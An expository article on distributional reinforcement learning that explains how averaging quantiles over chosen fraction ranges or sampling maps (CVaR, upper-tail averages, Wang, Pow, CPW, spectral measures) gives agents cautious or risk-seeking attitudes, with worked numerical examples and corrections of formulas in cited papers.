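# Quantile-based risk attitudes in distributional reinforcement learning

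## Returns, quantiles and attitudes to risk

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Most of its methods predict the average total reward that will follow each action. Distributional reinforcement learning, the subject of *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) by Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland, instead predicts the whole probability distribution of that total. The designer can then choose which part of the distribution the agent uses to compare actions. An agent that considers only the bad outcomes is cautious, one that considers only the good outcomes is risk-seeking, and one that counts all outcomes equally maximises the average, as an ordinary agent does. Quantiles, which mark positions in a distribution from the worst outcome to the best, let the designer specify the chosen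 part exactly.

### The return and why it is random

At each step, an agent is in a state, such as a board position or a set of sensor readings, and takes an action. Its environment then produces a numerical reward and a new state. In the standard model, the Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy specifies, for each state, which action the agent takes or the probability that it takes each action.

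The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

Z = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

The return can vary even when the policy is fixed. Morimura, Sugiyama and colleagues (2010), in *Nonparametric Return Distribution Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, trace this randomness to the transitions between states, the rewards, and the policy itself, which may choose actions at random. Bellemare (2023), in lecture slides titled *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, adds less obvious sources, including sensors too limited to show the full situation and noise in a machine's own movements.

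Two policies can have the same average return but very different risks. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) gives an example with one state, two actions and a discount factor of 1/2. One action always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. An agent that always takes the first action gets a return of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If it always takes the second, the first reward counts in full, the second counts half, the third a quarter, and so on. The rewards are then the binary digits of the return, so the return is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, and its average is also 1. A method that learns only averages cannot distinguish between the two policies. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this kind of case as the reason to model the distribution.

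Suppose the agent in the same example takes the sure action once and flips coins from then on. The return now lies anywhere between 1/2 and 3/2, a distribution that neither always taking the sure action nor always flipping coins produces. The return from an action depends on what the agent does afterwards, so a return distribution always belongs to a state, an action and a policy together. It is the distribution of the return after taking that action in that state and following that policy from there.

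### The quantile function

Suppose an action's return is 0 with probability 0.2, 4 with probability 0.5 and 10 with probability 0.3. The return's cumulative distribution function, F(z), gives the probability that the return is z or less. Its graph is a staircase that is zero for negative z, jumps to 0.2 at z = 0, to 0.7 at z = 4 and to 1 at z = 10, and is flat between jumps.

The quantile function reads this staircase in the other direction. One starts from a quantile fraction τ, a number between 0 and 1, and looks up the return at that position. On a staircase the lookup is ambiguous in two ways. No return has a cumulative probability of exactly 0.5, because F leaps over that value at z = 4. And every z from 0 to just under 4 has a cumulative probability of exactly 0.2. The usual convention, which Bellemare and colleagues follow, settles both cases:

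F⁻¹(τ) = inf{z : F(z) ≥ τ}

The quantile function at τ gives the smallest return whose cumulative probability is at least τ. In the example, the function has three flat stretches.

| Quantile fraction τ | Return F⁻¹(τ) | Width of the stretch |
|---|---|---|
| above 0, up to 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| above 0.2, up to 0.7 | 4 | 0.5 |
| above 0.7, up to 1 | 10 | 0.3 |

It may help to picture a hundred equally likely outcomes in a row from worst to best: twenty zeros, fifty fours, thirty tens. The fraction 0.35 points at the thirty-fifth, which is a four. (At exactly τ = 0 the formula gives minus infinity, since every number qualifies. A single point has no width, so no average changes on its account.)

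The average height of this function over all fractions from 0 to 1 is 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5. That is the same sum one would write down for the mean of the return, and the agreement is general:

E[Z] = ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(τ) dτ

This is because, if U is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, F⁻¹(U) is at most z exactly when U is at most F(z), which has probability F(z). So F⁻¹(U) has the same distribution as the return, and therefore the same mean. In the coin-flipping example, F(z) = z/2, so the quantile function is 2τ, and its average over the unit interval is 1, as before.

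Applying the quantile function to uniform random fractions generates sample returns, and averaging these samples estimates the mean. The mean gives every fraction equal weight, from the worst to the best, but an agent can weight the fractions differently.

### Three attitudes to risk

A second action that yields a return of 5 for certain has the same mean as the first action, which is a gamble. A risk-neutral agent ranks distributions by their means alone, so it is indifferent between the two. A risk-averse agent prefers the certain 5, and a risk-seeking agent prefers the gamble. A risk measure is a rule that gives each distribution a score. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses "risk-sensitive" for any such score that depends on more than the mean, so the term covers both risk-averse and risk-seeking attitudes.

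*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) gives the classical definition of the three attitudes, which uses expected utility. A utility function converts each return into a measure of worth, and the agent picks the action with the highest average worth. The agent is risk-neutral if the function is a straight line, risk-averse if it is concave, meaning that it flattens as returns grow, and risk-seeking if it is convex. For example, the agent prefers the certain 5 under a square-root utility (2.24 against about 1.95 for the gamble) and the gamble under a squared utility (38 against 25 for the certain 5).

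These attitudes can lead an agent to accept a lower average return. Under the square root, a certain 4 scores 2, which still beats the gamble, so the cautious agent gives up one unit of average return for certainty. Under the square, a certain 6 scores 36, which is less than the gamble's score, so the risk-seeking agent gambles despite the lower mean. Whether such a trade is sensible depends on what the user wants. *Parametric Return Density Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Morimura, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2012) points out that users sometimes want rare big wins and sometimes want to avoid a small chance of a large loss, and that maximising the average does not reliably achieve either.

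The three attitudes are different preferences, not errors of prediction. The agents in the example all use the same probabilities, including a 0.2 chance of ending with nothing. Enough trials would show that an agent was wrong to put that chance at 0.4, but no number of trials could refute a preference for the certain 4. An attitude to risk is part of what *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls control, which looks for the policy to follow, rather than prediction, which estimates the return of a fixed policy.

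A single choice may not show whether an agent is cautious or has the wrong probabilities. Suppose a risk-neutral agent wrongly assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to the outcomes 0, 4 and 10. It computes a mean of 4.2 for the gamble and takes the certain 5, just as a cautious agent with correct probabilities would.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

An agent can be unsure of its return because outcomes are random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because it does not know their true distribution (epistemic uncertainty). Suppose an action pays 10 with probability p and nothing otherwise. If the agent knows that p is 0.5, it knows that the mean payment is 5, but more experience will not help it predict the next payment. If p is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the overall chance of payment on a single try is still one half, but the mean is either 2 or 8, and the agent can learn which by repeating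 the action.

A return distribution is meant to describe aleatoric uncertainty. Bellemare and colleagues say that theirs describes the intrinsic randomness of the agent's interaction with its environment, not uncertainty about the environment itself. Dabney and colleagues give the same warning, using the terms intrinsic and parametric uncertainty. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows how to represent both. One samples a possible version of the environment's dynamics, computes the return distribution under it, and averages that distribution to get a single value. Repeating this gives a second distribution, over values, whose spread is the epistemic uncertainty. In the example with unknown p, those values are 2 and 8.

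A learned return distribution is only an estimate, and its width can have several causes. The Atari games on which Bellemare and colleagues tested their agent are deterministic, yet the learned distributions had considerable spread. In *Pong*, the exact timing of a reward depends on internal machine registers that the agent cannot observe, so the timing is effectively random to the agent. Over five consecutive frames of that game, the learned distribution had two peaks. Elsewhere, the distributions were often close to bell curves where the researchers had expected one or two sharp values, and they suspected that their method of rounding returns to a fixed grid was the cause. An agent that acts on the spread of its predictions will respond to spread produced by rounding as if it were genuine risk.

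### How the field came to learn distributions

Jaquette (1973), in *Markov Decision Processes with a New Optimality Criterion*, proposed an early criterion that uses more than the mean. It compares policies by the moments of the return in order, preferring the highest mean, then the lowest second moment among policies that tie, then the highest third moment, and so on. Jaquette described this as being a little risk-averse, as the example above shows. The certain 5 and the gamble have the same mean, but the certain 5 wins because its second moment is lower (25 against 38). A certain 4 would lose to the gamble because its mean is lower.

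Sobel (1982), in *The variance of discounted Markov decision processes*, gave formulae for the variance and higher moments of the return, and discussed the obstacles to using the variance formula in an algorithm that maximises the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Chung and Sobel (1987) studied the return's distribution functions and applied fixed-point theory to the equations that link them. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2024) traces the distributional Bellman equation, which links the return distribution of one state to those of its successors, to Sobel's 1982 paper, while *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* starts its account with Chung and Sobel. The 1987 paper seems the better starting point for the distribution itself, since Sobel's earlier formulae concern its moments.

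In 2010 Morimura and colleagues turned the recursion into a learning method. Their agent kept a table of sample returns for each state and updated the samples from experience. It scored actions by the average of the best share c of returns if it was risk-taking, or of the worst share c if it was cautious, with c = 1 giving the mean. The method therefore already had the central device of quantile-based risk attitudes, but it only suited problems small enough for a table. They tested this scoring as an aid to exploration in a chain of fourteen states, where every step to the right gave a reward of −1 except the last, which gave 30. The share c rose from 0 to 1 over the first 3,000 steps, so the agent began by pursuing the best possible outcomes and ended up risk-neutral. They expected this type of agent to get stuck often in states with very noisy rewards.

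Bellemare and colleagues brought return distributions into deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network replaces the table, and argued that the distribution should be central whether or not risk is a concern. Across 57 Atari games, their agent reached a median score of 178% of a human baseline. DQN, the earlier deep agent whose network they built on, predicts only average returns and reached 79%. The new agent still chose the action with the highest mean return, so the gain did not come from any attitude to risk. The researchers left other ways of using the distribution to choose actions to future work.

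Dabney and colleagues continued that work the following year with the implicit quantile network, which takes the state and a quantile fraction τ as inputs and outputs the return at that quantile for each action. If the agent samples τ uniformly between 0 and 1 and averages the outputs, it estimates the mean return and is risk-neutral. If it instead samples τ uniformly between 0 and some η below 1, the same network scores each action by the average of the worst fraction η of its returns.

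## How a range of quantile fractions defines a risk attitude

Drawing τ between 0 and η is one case of a more general rule. The designer picks two fractions a and b, with 0 ≤ a < b ≤ 1, and the agent scores each action by the average height of its quantile function between them:

score over [a, b] = 1/(b − a) × ∫ₐᵇ F⁻¹(τ) dτ

The agent then takes the action with the highest score. Its attitude to risk depends on where the designer puts the interval [a, b], called the fraction range.

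For example, an agent might choose among three actions. Action A always gives a return of 5. B gives 2, 6 or 10, and C gives −4, 4 or 16, both with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The quantile functions of B and C are step functions that jump at 0.25 and 0.75, while A's is constant.

| Fraction range | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.25] | 5 | 2 | −4 | A |
| [0, 1] | 5 | 6 | 5 | B |
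| [0.75, 1] | 5 | 10 | 16 | C |

The distributions are the same in every row, but the choice changes each time. The full range is the risk-neutral case.

### The worst share of returns

The average of the quantiles over fractions in [0, α] is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α, also called expected shortfall or average value-at-risk. It equals the mean at α = 1 and approaches the worst possible return as α shrinks towards 0. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, consider the worst case too pessimistic a criterion for random systems. A pure worst-case analysis has to allow for events of probability zero, such as a fair coin that never lands heads.

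The level at which the agent stops choosing A follows from B's staircase. For α up to 0.25, the range contains only twos, and B scores 2. Between 0.25 and 0.75 some of the sixes enter, and the score is

(0.25 × 2 + (α − 0.25) × 6)/α = 6 − 1/α

B's score reaches only 4.67 at α = 0.75. Above that level, the average also includes the tens, and the score becomes 10 − 4/α, which equals 5 at α = 0.8. The agent therefore picks A below 0.8 and B above it. It never picks C, whose score in the last stretch is 16 − 11/α and reaches 5 only at α = 1, where B's score is 6.

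The effect of a given α depends on the distributions that the agent is comparing. In this example, an α of 0.7 leaves out only the best 30% of returns but leads to the same choice as an α of 0.01, because B's average exceeds 5 only when its best quarter of returns is included.

Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, proved that the average over [0, α] never falls as α rises, and that it changes continuously, even for discrete distributions. The CVaR of a gamble is therefore never above its mean, so a certain payment equal to the mean always scores at least as well as the gamble, as expected of a risk-averse agent. For example, A and C both have a mean of 5, but A scores higher at every α below 1.

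CVaR is the mean of the worst α fraction of returns. It is often described as the mean of the returns at or below the α-quantile, and *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* states that this is correct if the quantile function is strictly increasing. The two means can differ when the quantile function is a staircase. At α = 0.5, the worst half of B's distribution is split equally between returns of 2 and 6, so its CVaR is 4. The 0.5-quantile is 6, but returns of 6 or less make up three quarters of the distribution, and their conditional mean is 4.67. An agent that used the conditional mean instead of CVaR would switch from A to B just above α = 0.75 instead of at 0.8.

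Křetínský and Meggendorfer give an example in which a similar mistake has odder results. Half of the probability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other half is at 2. Suppose one adds up all returns at or below the α-quantile, weighted by probability, and divides by α. The result falls as α rises from 0.5 to 1, even though a larger α should include more of the best outcome. At α = 0.75, this calculation gives 1.67. Their corrected definition counts only as much of the probability at 2 as is needed to reach a total of α, and gives 1.

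Acerbi and Tasche use an equivalent correction and prove that it equals the average of the quantile function over [0, α]. Their proof uses the same uniform draw U that links the full average to the mean. The event U ≤ α has probability exactly α, even if the boundary falls within a lump of probability at a single value. An agent that works with quantile fractions therefore needs no special treatment for these lumps.

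### The best share of returns

The average over [1 − α, 1] is the upper-tail average. Here a small α makes the agent bold. For α up to 0.25, C scores 16 and B scores 10. Once α passes 0.75, the range reaches into the worst quarter of both actions, and the scores are

B: 2 + 4/α and C: 9/α − 4

B and C both score 6.8 at α = 5/6. The agent picks C below that level and B above it. It never picks A, because B's upper-tail average is at least 6 at every α.

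The upper-tail average at α can be found by negating every return, taking the CVaR at the same α and negating the result. It is therefore never below the mean, so a gamble scores at least as well as a guaranteed payment equal to its mean. An agent that uses this range prefers C to A at every α below 1.

The mean equals α times the average of the worst share α of outcomes, plus 1 − α times the average of the rest. For B at α = 0.25, this is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 7.33 = 6. A cautious agent uses only the first term.

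### Estimating the score by sampling

Averaging sampled quantiles works for any range, not only for the mean. If the agent draws K fractions uniformly from [a, b], the probability density is 1/(b − a) everywhere in the range, so the expected value of the average is exactly the score:

score ≈ (F⁻¹(τ₁) + … + F⁻¹(τ_K))/K

Dabney and colleagues used K = 32 in all their experiments, after informal tests in which the number seemed to matter little. The example suggests that it could matter when actions have similar scores. Over the full range, the true scores of B and C are only 1 apart, while estimates from 32 draws have standard errors of 0.5 for B and about 1.3 for C. Even if the agent uses the same 32 fractions for every action, as theirs does, it scores C above B in a little under a tenth of decisions. Over [0, 0.25], a single draw gives the exact score because all three quantile functions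 are flat there.

A fixed grid removes the randomness. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Zhang, Chang et al., 2026) divides the unit interval into K equal parts and looks up the return at the midpoint of each. It proves that the plain average of these values differs from the mean by at most the gap between the best and worst returns divided by 2K. For C, with returns from −4 to 16, a grid of 32 points limits the error to 0.31. The actual error is zero because the jumps at 0.25 and 0.75 fall on the boundaries between parts. To estimate CVaR on this grid, the agent averages only the points in the lower tail.

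### A range that leaves out both tails

The range does not have to start at 0 or end at 1. Over [0.25, 0.75], A scores 5, B scores 6 and C scores 4, so the agent picks B, as a risk-neutral agent would, but only by coincidence. If B's worst return were −1,000 instead of 2, its mean would drop to −244.5, but its score over the middle range would still be 6 and the agent would still choose it. Likewise, a best return of 1,000 for C would not change its score or the agent's choice. The agent ignores both the lowest and the highest returns, so its attitude is neither cautious nor bold.

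In finance this average, with its sign reversed so that a higher number means more risk, is called Range Value-at-Risk. *Evaluating Range Value at Risk Forecasts* (2019) presents it as a compromise between robustness and coherence, which no risk measure can fully combine. Robustness means that small errors in the data or the assumed distribution barely change the estimate. Coherence is a set of consistency conditions that CVaR satisfies. An average that skips the extremes is more robust, which is attractive if the ends of the distribution are poorly known.

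A middle range breaks the coherence condition that two gambles held together never score worse than the sum of their separate scores. Suppose each of two independent gambles pays 2 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Over [0.25, 0.75], each scores 2 because its loss lies just outside the range. If the agent holds both, the chance of at least one loss is 0.36, so losses reach into the range and the pair scores 1.36 instead of 4. Over [0, 0.25], the pair scores −9.92, which is better than the separate scores' sum of −15.2. Mi, Pan and Xu (2026) point out in *Dynamic Portfolio Selection under Range Value-at-Risk with Logarithmic Returns* that this failure is possible whenever the range starts above 0, as it does for the upper-tail average.

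Their main results concern an investor who trades continuously and tries only to minimise the Range Value-at-Risk of the logarithmic return. If the range of quantile fractions starts above 0, the best plan may leave the investor with nothing in sufficiently bad markets. The logarithmic return is then minus infinity, but those markets fall in the part of the distribution that the criterion excludes. Wealth in those markets costs money without improving the criterion, so the investor spends the budget on wealth in other markets. Putting any positive weight on the average logarithmic return rules this plan out, because a positive chance of ruin makes that average minus infinity.

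This objection is stronger than the altered version of B, in which the agent only happened to overlook a disaster, because here the optimiser allows ruin in the ignored states to improve its results in the others. A reinforcement learning agent that uses a middle range of quantile fractions has the same incentive wherever its actions allow such a trade.

### A single fraction

If the range shrinks to a point, the score is the quantile function at one fraction, which is value-at-risk up to a sign. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (2026) studies agents with this kind of objective and describes small values of τ as conservative and large ones as aggressive. This seems to hold in the example, where the agent picks A for fractions up to 0.25, B from 0.25 to 0.75, and C above 0.75.

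A single quantile does not measure how bad the returns below it are. At τ = 0.3, B scores 6 and beats A, but it would score the same if the worst quarter of its returns were −1,000. B's CVaR at level 0.3 is 2.67, and that change would lower it to about −832. Křetínský and Meggendorfer quote a description of value-at-risk as "seductive, but dangerous", and Acerbi and Tasche also criticize it for not reflecting the severity of losses.

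Value-at-risk also depends on which convention is used where the quantile function jumps. At exactly τ = 0.25, the convention used so far gives B a score of 2. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) defines value-at-risk as the largest number that qualifies as the quantile, which gives B a score of 6 and changes the agent's choice from A to B. CVaR is the same under both conventions because it averages over a range of fractions, and a difference at a single fraction doesn't change that average.

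More data does not settle the matter either. Acerbi and Tasche show that if one samples B's return n times and sorts the results, the value a quarter of the way up keeps switching between 2 and 6 however large n becomes. But the average of the worst quarter of the sample converges to 2.

### Ties and certain returns

Two actions that differ only outside the range receive the same score. Over [0, 0.25], B scores the same as an action that always gives a return of 2, although B never gives less than 2 and gives at least 6 three times out of four. Zhang and colleagues object to CVaR because the quantiles above α do not affect the decision. Learned quantile functions will rarely produce an exact tie, so small estimation errors may determine which action the agent takes.

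A simple remedy is to mix in some of the mean. With a weight of 0.9 on CVaR and 0.1 on the mean, B scores 2.4 and the certain 2 scores 2. The agent is still cautious when choosing between A and B, since A scores 5 under the same mixture. Another remedy is to replace the sharp cut-off with weights that decrease gradually across the fractions.

Ignoring the upper part of the distribution also slows some kinds of learning. Methods that adjust a policy directly from sampled episodes typically use only the worst fraction α of them. At α = 0.1, nine episodes in ten contribute nothing to the update. Luo and Delage describe this waste and adopt the term "blindness to success" for the neglect of episodes that went well. They add that learning can stop if the worst returns are all equal, because the update weights each episode by how far its return falls below the α-quantile. This happens with B at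 α = 0.25, where every return in the worst quarter is 2, so every weight is zero.

If a return is certain, its quantile function is flat and every range gives the same score. An agent choosing among certain returns therefore picks the largest one, whatever its attitude to risk. Risk attitude can also make no difference to the choice even when returns are quite random. For example, an action that returns 3, 7 or 11 with B's probabilities is as risky as B, but its quantile function is above B's at every fraction, so it scores higher under every range.

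Attitudes to risk can matter only where quantile functions cross. In the example, A's line is above B's staircase up to a quantile fraction of 0.25 and below it afterwards, and B's is above C's up to 0.75. These crossings allow a cautious agent and a bold one to disagree.

### Costs instead of returns

So far, a higher number has always been better, but many safety problems use costs, such as damage or energy consumed. The bad outcomes are then at the top of the distribution, so a cautious agent must look at the highest costs. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) train agents to collect reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit. In one of their test environments, a maze, the short route costs less on average than the long one but carries a small chance of a cost far above the limit.

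Suppose the cost of each action in the example is 20 minus its return. A then costs 15, B costs 10, 14 or 18, and C costs 4, 16 or 24. A cautious agent averages the costs over [0.75, 1], which gives scores of 15, 18 and 24, and chooses A because it has the lowest score. If the designer switched to costs but kept the range [0, 0.25], which is cautious for returns, the scores would be 15, 10 and 4, and the agent would become risk-seeking and choose C.

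The meaning of α also varies. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) uses it for the share of outcomes in the bad tail, so 0.05 is a strict setting. *Conditional value-at-risk under reward-penalty mechanism with applications to robust portfolio management* (2026) uses it for a confidence level and averages over [α, 1], so 0.95 is a strict setting. *Environmental contours and optimal design* (2020) integrates from 0 to α, as one would for returns, but counts the fractions from the highest value down.

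McCarthy and colleagues use both meanings of α in one paper. Their definition uses the worst fraction α of costs, while their formula for the learned critic averages over [α, 1]. The two agree only at α = 0.5. At α = 0.1, the definition covers the highest-cost tenth of outcomes, while the formula covers all but the lowest-cost tenth.

A similar error affects a named version of the upper-tail average. In *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu and Amato (2020) wanted agents that learn together to pursue the best possible returns at first and become risk-neutral later. They introduced Conditional Value-not-at-Risk (CVnaR), which they described as drawing fractions uniformly from [η, 1]. This is the upper-tail average with α = 1 − η, which is risk-neutral at η = 0 and becomes more risk-seeking as η rises.

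But their printed formula replaces a uniform fraction τ with 1 − ητ, which produces fractions in [1 − η, 1]. Here η is the share of best outcomes the agent considers, so a smaller η makes it more risk-seeking. At η = 0.9, the described range [0.9, 1] gives B a score of 10 and C a score of 16, so the agent picks C. The formula's range, [0.1, 1], gives B 6.44 and C 6, so it picks B. Lyu and Amato lower η during training to make the agents less risk-seeking, but under the printed formula this would make them more so. The map η + (1 − η)τ produces the range they describe.

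## Sampling maps, distortion functions and utility

A fraction range gives equal weight to every quantile inside it and none to the rest. A designer who wants a more gradual weighting can choose a sampling map β, a function that moves each uniformly drawn fraction to a new position between 0 and 1 before the agent looks up the return there. The score of an action is the average of those returns:

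score = E[F⁻¹(β(U))], where U is uniform between 0 and 1

Sampling from the range [a, b] is the special case where the map is a straight line, β(τ) = a + (b − a)τ. A curved map concentrates the draws in some places and thins them out in others. For example, β(τ) = τ² sends every draw below 0.5 to a position below 0.25, so half the agent's samples come from the worst quarter of returns.

### From the sampling map to the weights

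The map shows where each draw goes, but not how much each quantile counts. To find that, suppose that β rises continuously from 0 to 1 without flat stretches, so that it has an inverse, h = β⁻¹. The moved fraction β(U) is at most u exactly when U is at most h(u), which has probability h(u) because U is uniform. So h is the cumulative distribution function of the moved fractions, and averaging the quantile function over them gives

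E[F⁻¹(β(U))] = ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(u) dh(u) = ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(u) dβ⁻¹(u)

The weight on each fraction is the slope of h at that fraction. Substituting u = β(τ) in the integral of F⁻¹(β(τ)) over τ gives the same result.

The sampled return F⁻¹(β(U)) is at most z exactly when β(U) is at most F(z), and this happens with probability h(F(z)). The score is therefore the ordinary mean of an altered distribution, in which h(F(z)) replaces F(z). Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) define a distortion function this way in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?*.

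If β(τ) = τ², then h is the square root. Action B from the earlier example returns 2, 6 or 10 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so its cumulative probabilities are 0.25, 0.75 and 1. The square root turns them into 0.5, 0.87 and 1. The three returns then have effective probabilities of 0.5, 0.37 and 0.13, and B scores 4.54 instead of 6. The agent now prefers action A, which always returns 5.

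The map for CVaR, β(τ) = ητ, never goes above η, so its inverse has to be extended to h(u) = u/η for u up to η and h(u) = 1 beyond. The slope of h is 1/η below η and 0 above it, as CVaR requires.

### Errors of direction

Dabney and colleagues print the score as ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(τ) dβ(τ), with β where its inverse belongs. For β(τ) = ητ, this integral is η times the mean, not CVaR, so a programmer who implemented it would get a risk-neutral agent. At η = 0.25, the integral is 1.25 for A and C and 1.5 for B, so the agent would choose B instead of the cautious choice, A. The mistake does not affect their algorithm, which averages sampled returns at the positions β(τ). They use the name "distortion risk measure" for both h and β, which makes the two easy to confuse. Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by writing each sampling map as h⁻¹.

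Rawat's survey contains a different reversal. It weights fraction τ by h′(1 − τ) and gives h(τ) = min(τ/α, 1) as the function for CVaR. This weight is positive only for τ above 1 − α, so the formula averages the best α share of returns. B would score 10 at α = 0.25. The sampling rule a few lines later, which draws τ uniformly between 0 and α, is correct.

Rawat's formula would suit costs. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and Wei, 2026) applies h to the probability that a cost is at least x, and defines the score as ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(1 − u) dh(u). With the same h, this score is the average of the highest fraction α of costs, which is the average a cautious agent should use.

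### Concave and convex

If h is concave, its slope decreases, so low quantiles count more than high ones and the agent is risk-averse. A convex h makes the agent risk-seeking. The rule reverses for the sampling map, which is the inverse of h, because the inverse of an increasing concave function is convex. For example, the convex sampling map τ² and its inverse, the concave distortion function √τ, describe the same risk-averse agent.

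Dabney and colleagues mistakenly apply the rule for h to a curve they use as a sampling map. Bodnar, Li and colleagues (2019) repeat the mistake explicitly in *Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping*, writing that a concave β makes a policy risk-averse. But two of the maps they correctly list as risk-averse, Wang(−0.75) and Pow(−2), are convex.

Even for h, the rule holds only if h acts on the probability of an outcome at least as bad as a given one. For returns this is the probability of z or less, and for costs it is the probability of x or more. *Coherent Distortion Risk Measures* states the corresponding result for insurance losses, that a concave distortion function preserves stop-loss order. In this order, one loss is worse than another if its expected excess over each threshold is at least as large. Rawat's formula violates the condition on h by applying h to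 the probability of doing well, so its concave h produces a risk-seeking agent.

### Five families of sampling maps

Dabney and colleagues describe five families, each with a parameter η:

- CVaR: β(τ) = ητ
- Wang: β(τ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + η), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution
- Pow: β(τ) = τ^(1/(1+|η|)) for η ≥ 0, and 1 − (1 − τ)^(1/(1+|η|)) for η < 0
- CPW: β(τ) = τ^η / (τ^η + (1 − τ)^η)^(1/η)
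- Norm: the average of η independent uniform draws

The table shows how six settings map three fractions, and the scores for B and C under each setting. C returns −4, 4 or 16 with the same probabilities as B, and A scores 5 under every setting. Bodnar and colleagues used all six settings to train robots to grasp objects.

| Setting | 0.1 goes to | 0.5 goes to | 0.9 goes to | Score of B | Score of C | Choice |
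|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR(0.25) | 0.025 | 0.125 | 0.225 | 2 | −4 | A |
| Pow(−2) | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 3.75 | −0.44 | A |
| Wang(−0.75) | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 4.19 | 0.69 | A |
| CPW(0.71) | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 5.75 | 4.04 | B |
| Norm(3) | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 6 | 4.28 | B |
| Wang(0.75) | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 7.81 | 9.74 | C |

The Wang map converts a fraction into a position on the normal curve, shifts it by η and converts it back. The fraction 0.5 sits at position 0, so a shift of −0.75 takes it to Φ(−0.75), or about 0.23. If the returns are normally distributed, the Wang score is the mean plus η standard deviations. Unlike CVaR, a cautious Wang map gives every quantile some weight, so B scores 4.19 instead of tying with a guaranteed return of 2, as it does under CVaR(0.25).

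The Pow(−2) score is the expected worst of three independent returns, because its distortion function, h(u) = 1 − (1 − u)³, is the probability that the lowest of three uniform draws is at most u. Pow(2) gives the expected best of three, which is 8.25 for B.

Norm(3) pulls fractions towards the middle, so the worst and best tenths of returns each contribute less than half a percent of the total weight. It computes each fraction from three draws, but applying the inverse of the fractions' cumulative distribution function h to a single uniform draw gives the same distribution. The table uses that inverse.

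### Why CPW works backwards as a sampling map

The cumulative probability weighting (CPW) curve comes from cumulative prospect theory, which describes how people choose between gambles. It originally acted on probabilities. Tversky and Wakker (1995), in *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights*, study how such weights account for people's mixture of risk aversion and risk seeking. Dabney and colleagues chose η = 0.71 because earlier research had found that this value matched human subjects most closely.

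If CPW(0.71) is the distortion function h, the worst tenth of outcomes gets a weight of 0.17 instead of 0.1, and the best tenth gets 1 − 0.79 = 0.21. Extreme outcomes therefore count for more than their probabilities, as in prospect theory. But if the same curve is the sampling map, it moves draws at 0.1 and 0.9 inwards, to 0.17 and 0.79. The worst tenth then gets a weight of about 0.045 and the best tenth about 0.03.

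Dabney and colleagues correctly note that their version reduces the impact of the tails. The people in the experiments treated extreme outcomes in the opposite way, so the human data do not support using 0.71 like this. An agent meant to imitate those people would need the inverse of the curve as its sampling map.

The CPW entry in the appendix by Zhou and colleagues could also mislead readers, because it repeats the Wang formula, again with 0.71 as the recommended value. With that value, the formula maps 0.5 to 0.76, so an agent using it would be clearly risk-seeking.

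### Spectral risk measures

A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of quantiles in which no quantile counts for more than a worse one:

score = ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(u) φ(u) du

The weight function φ is nonnegative and nonincreasing, and it integrates to 1. It is the derivative of a concave function h. *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* (Acerbi, 2001) calls φ the risk aversion function and gives the conditions under which the measure is coherent.

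*Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) also gives an equivalent definition, as a weighted mixture of CVaR levels. CVaR at level α puts a constant weight of 1/α on the fractions from 0 to α. Because each of these ranges starts at 0, the combined weight can only step down as the fraction increases, and with infinitely many levels it can become a smooth curve. For example, half CVaR(0.25) and half the mean gives a weight of 2.5 up to 0.25 and 0.5 after that. B has a CVaR(0.25) of 2 and a mean of 6, so it scores 4.

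Pow(−2) is a smooth case, with weight function φ(u) = 3(1 − u)². The corresponding mixture of CVaRs has density 6α(1 − α) at level α, which is largest at α = 0.5. Pow(−2) is therefore much less risk-averse than CVaR at a small α, even though it is the expected worst of three returns. Wang maps with a negative η are also spectral. CPW, Norm and any range that starts above 0 are not, because each gives some quantile more weight than a lower one.

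### Choosing a distortion function

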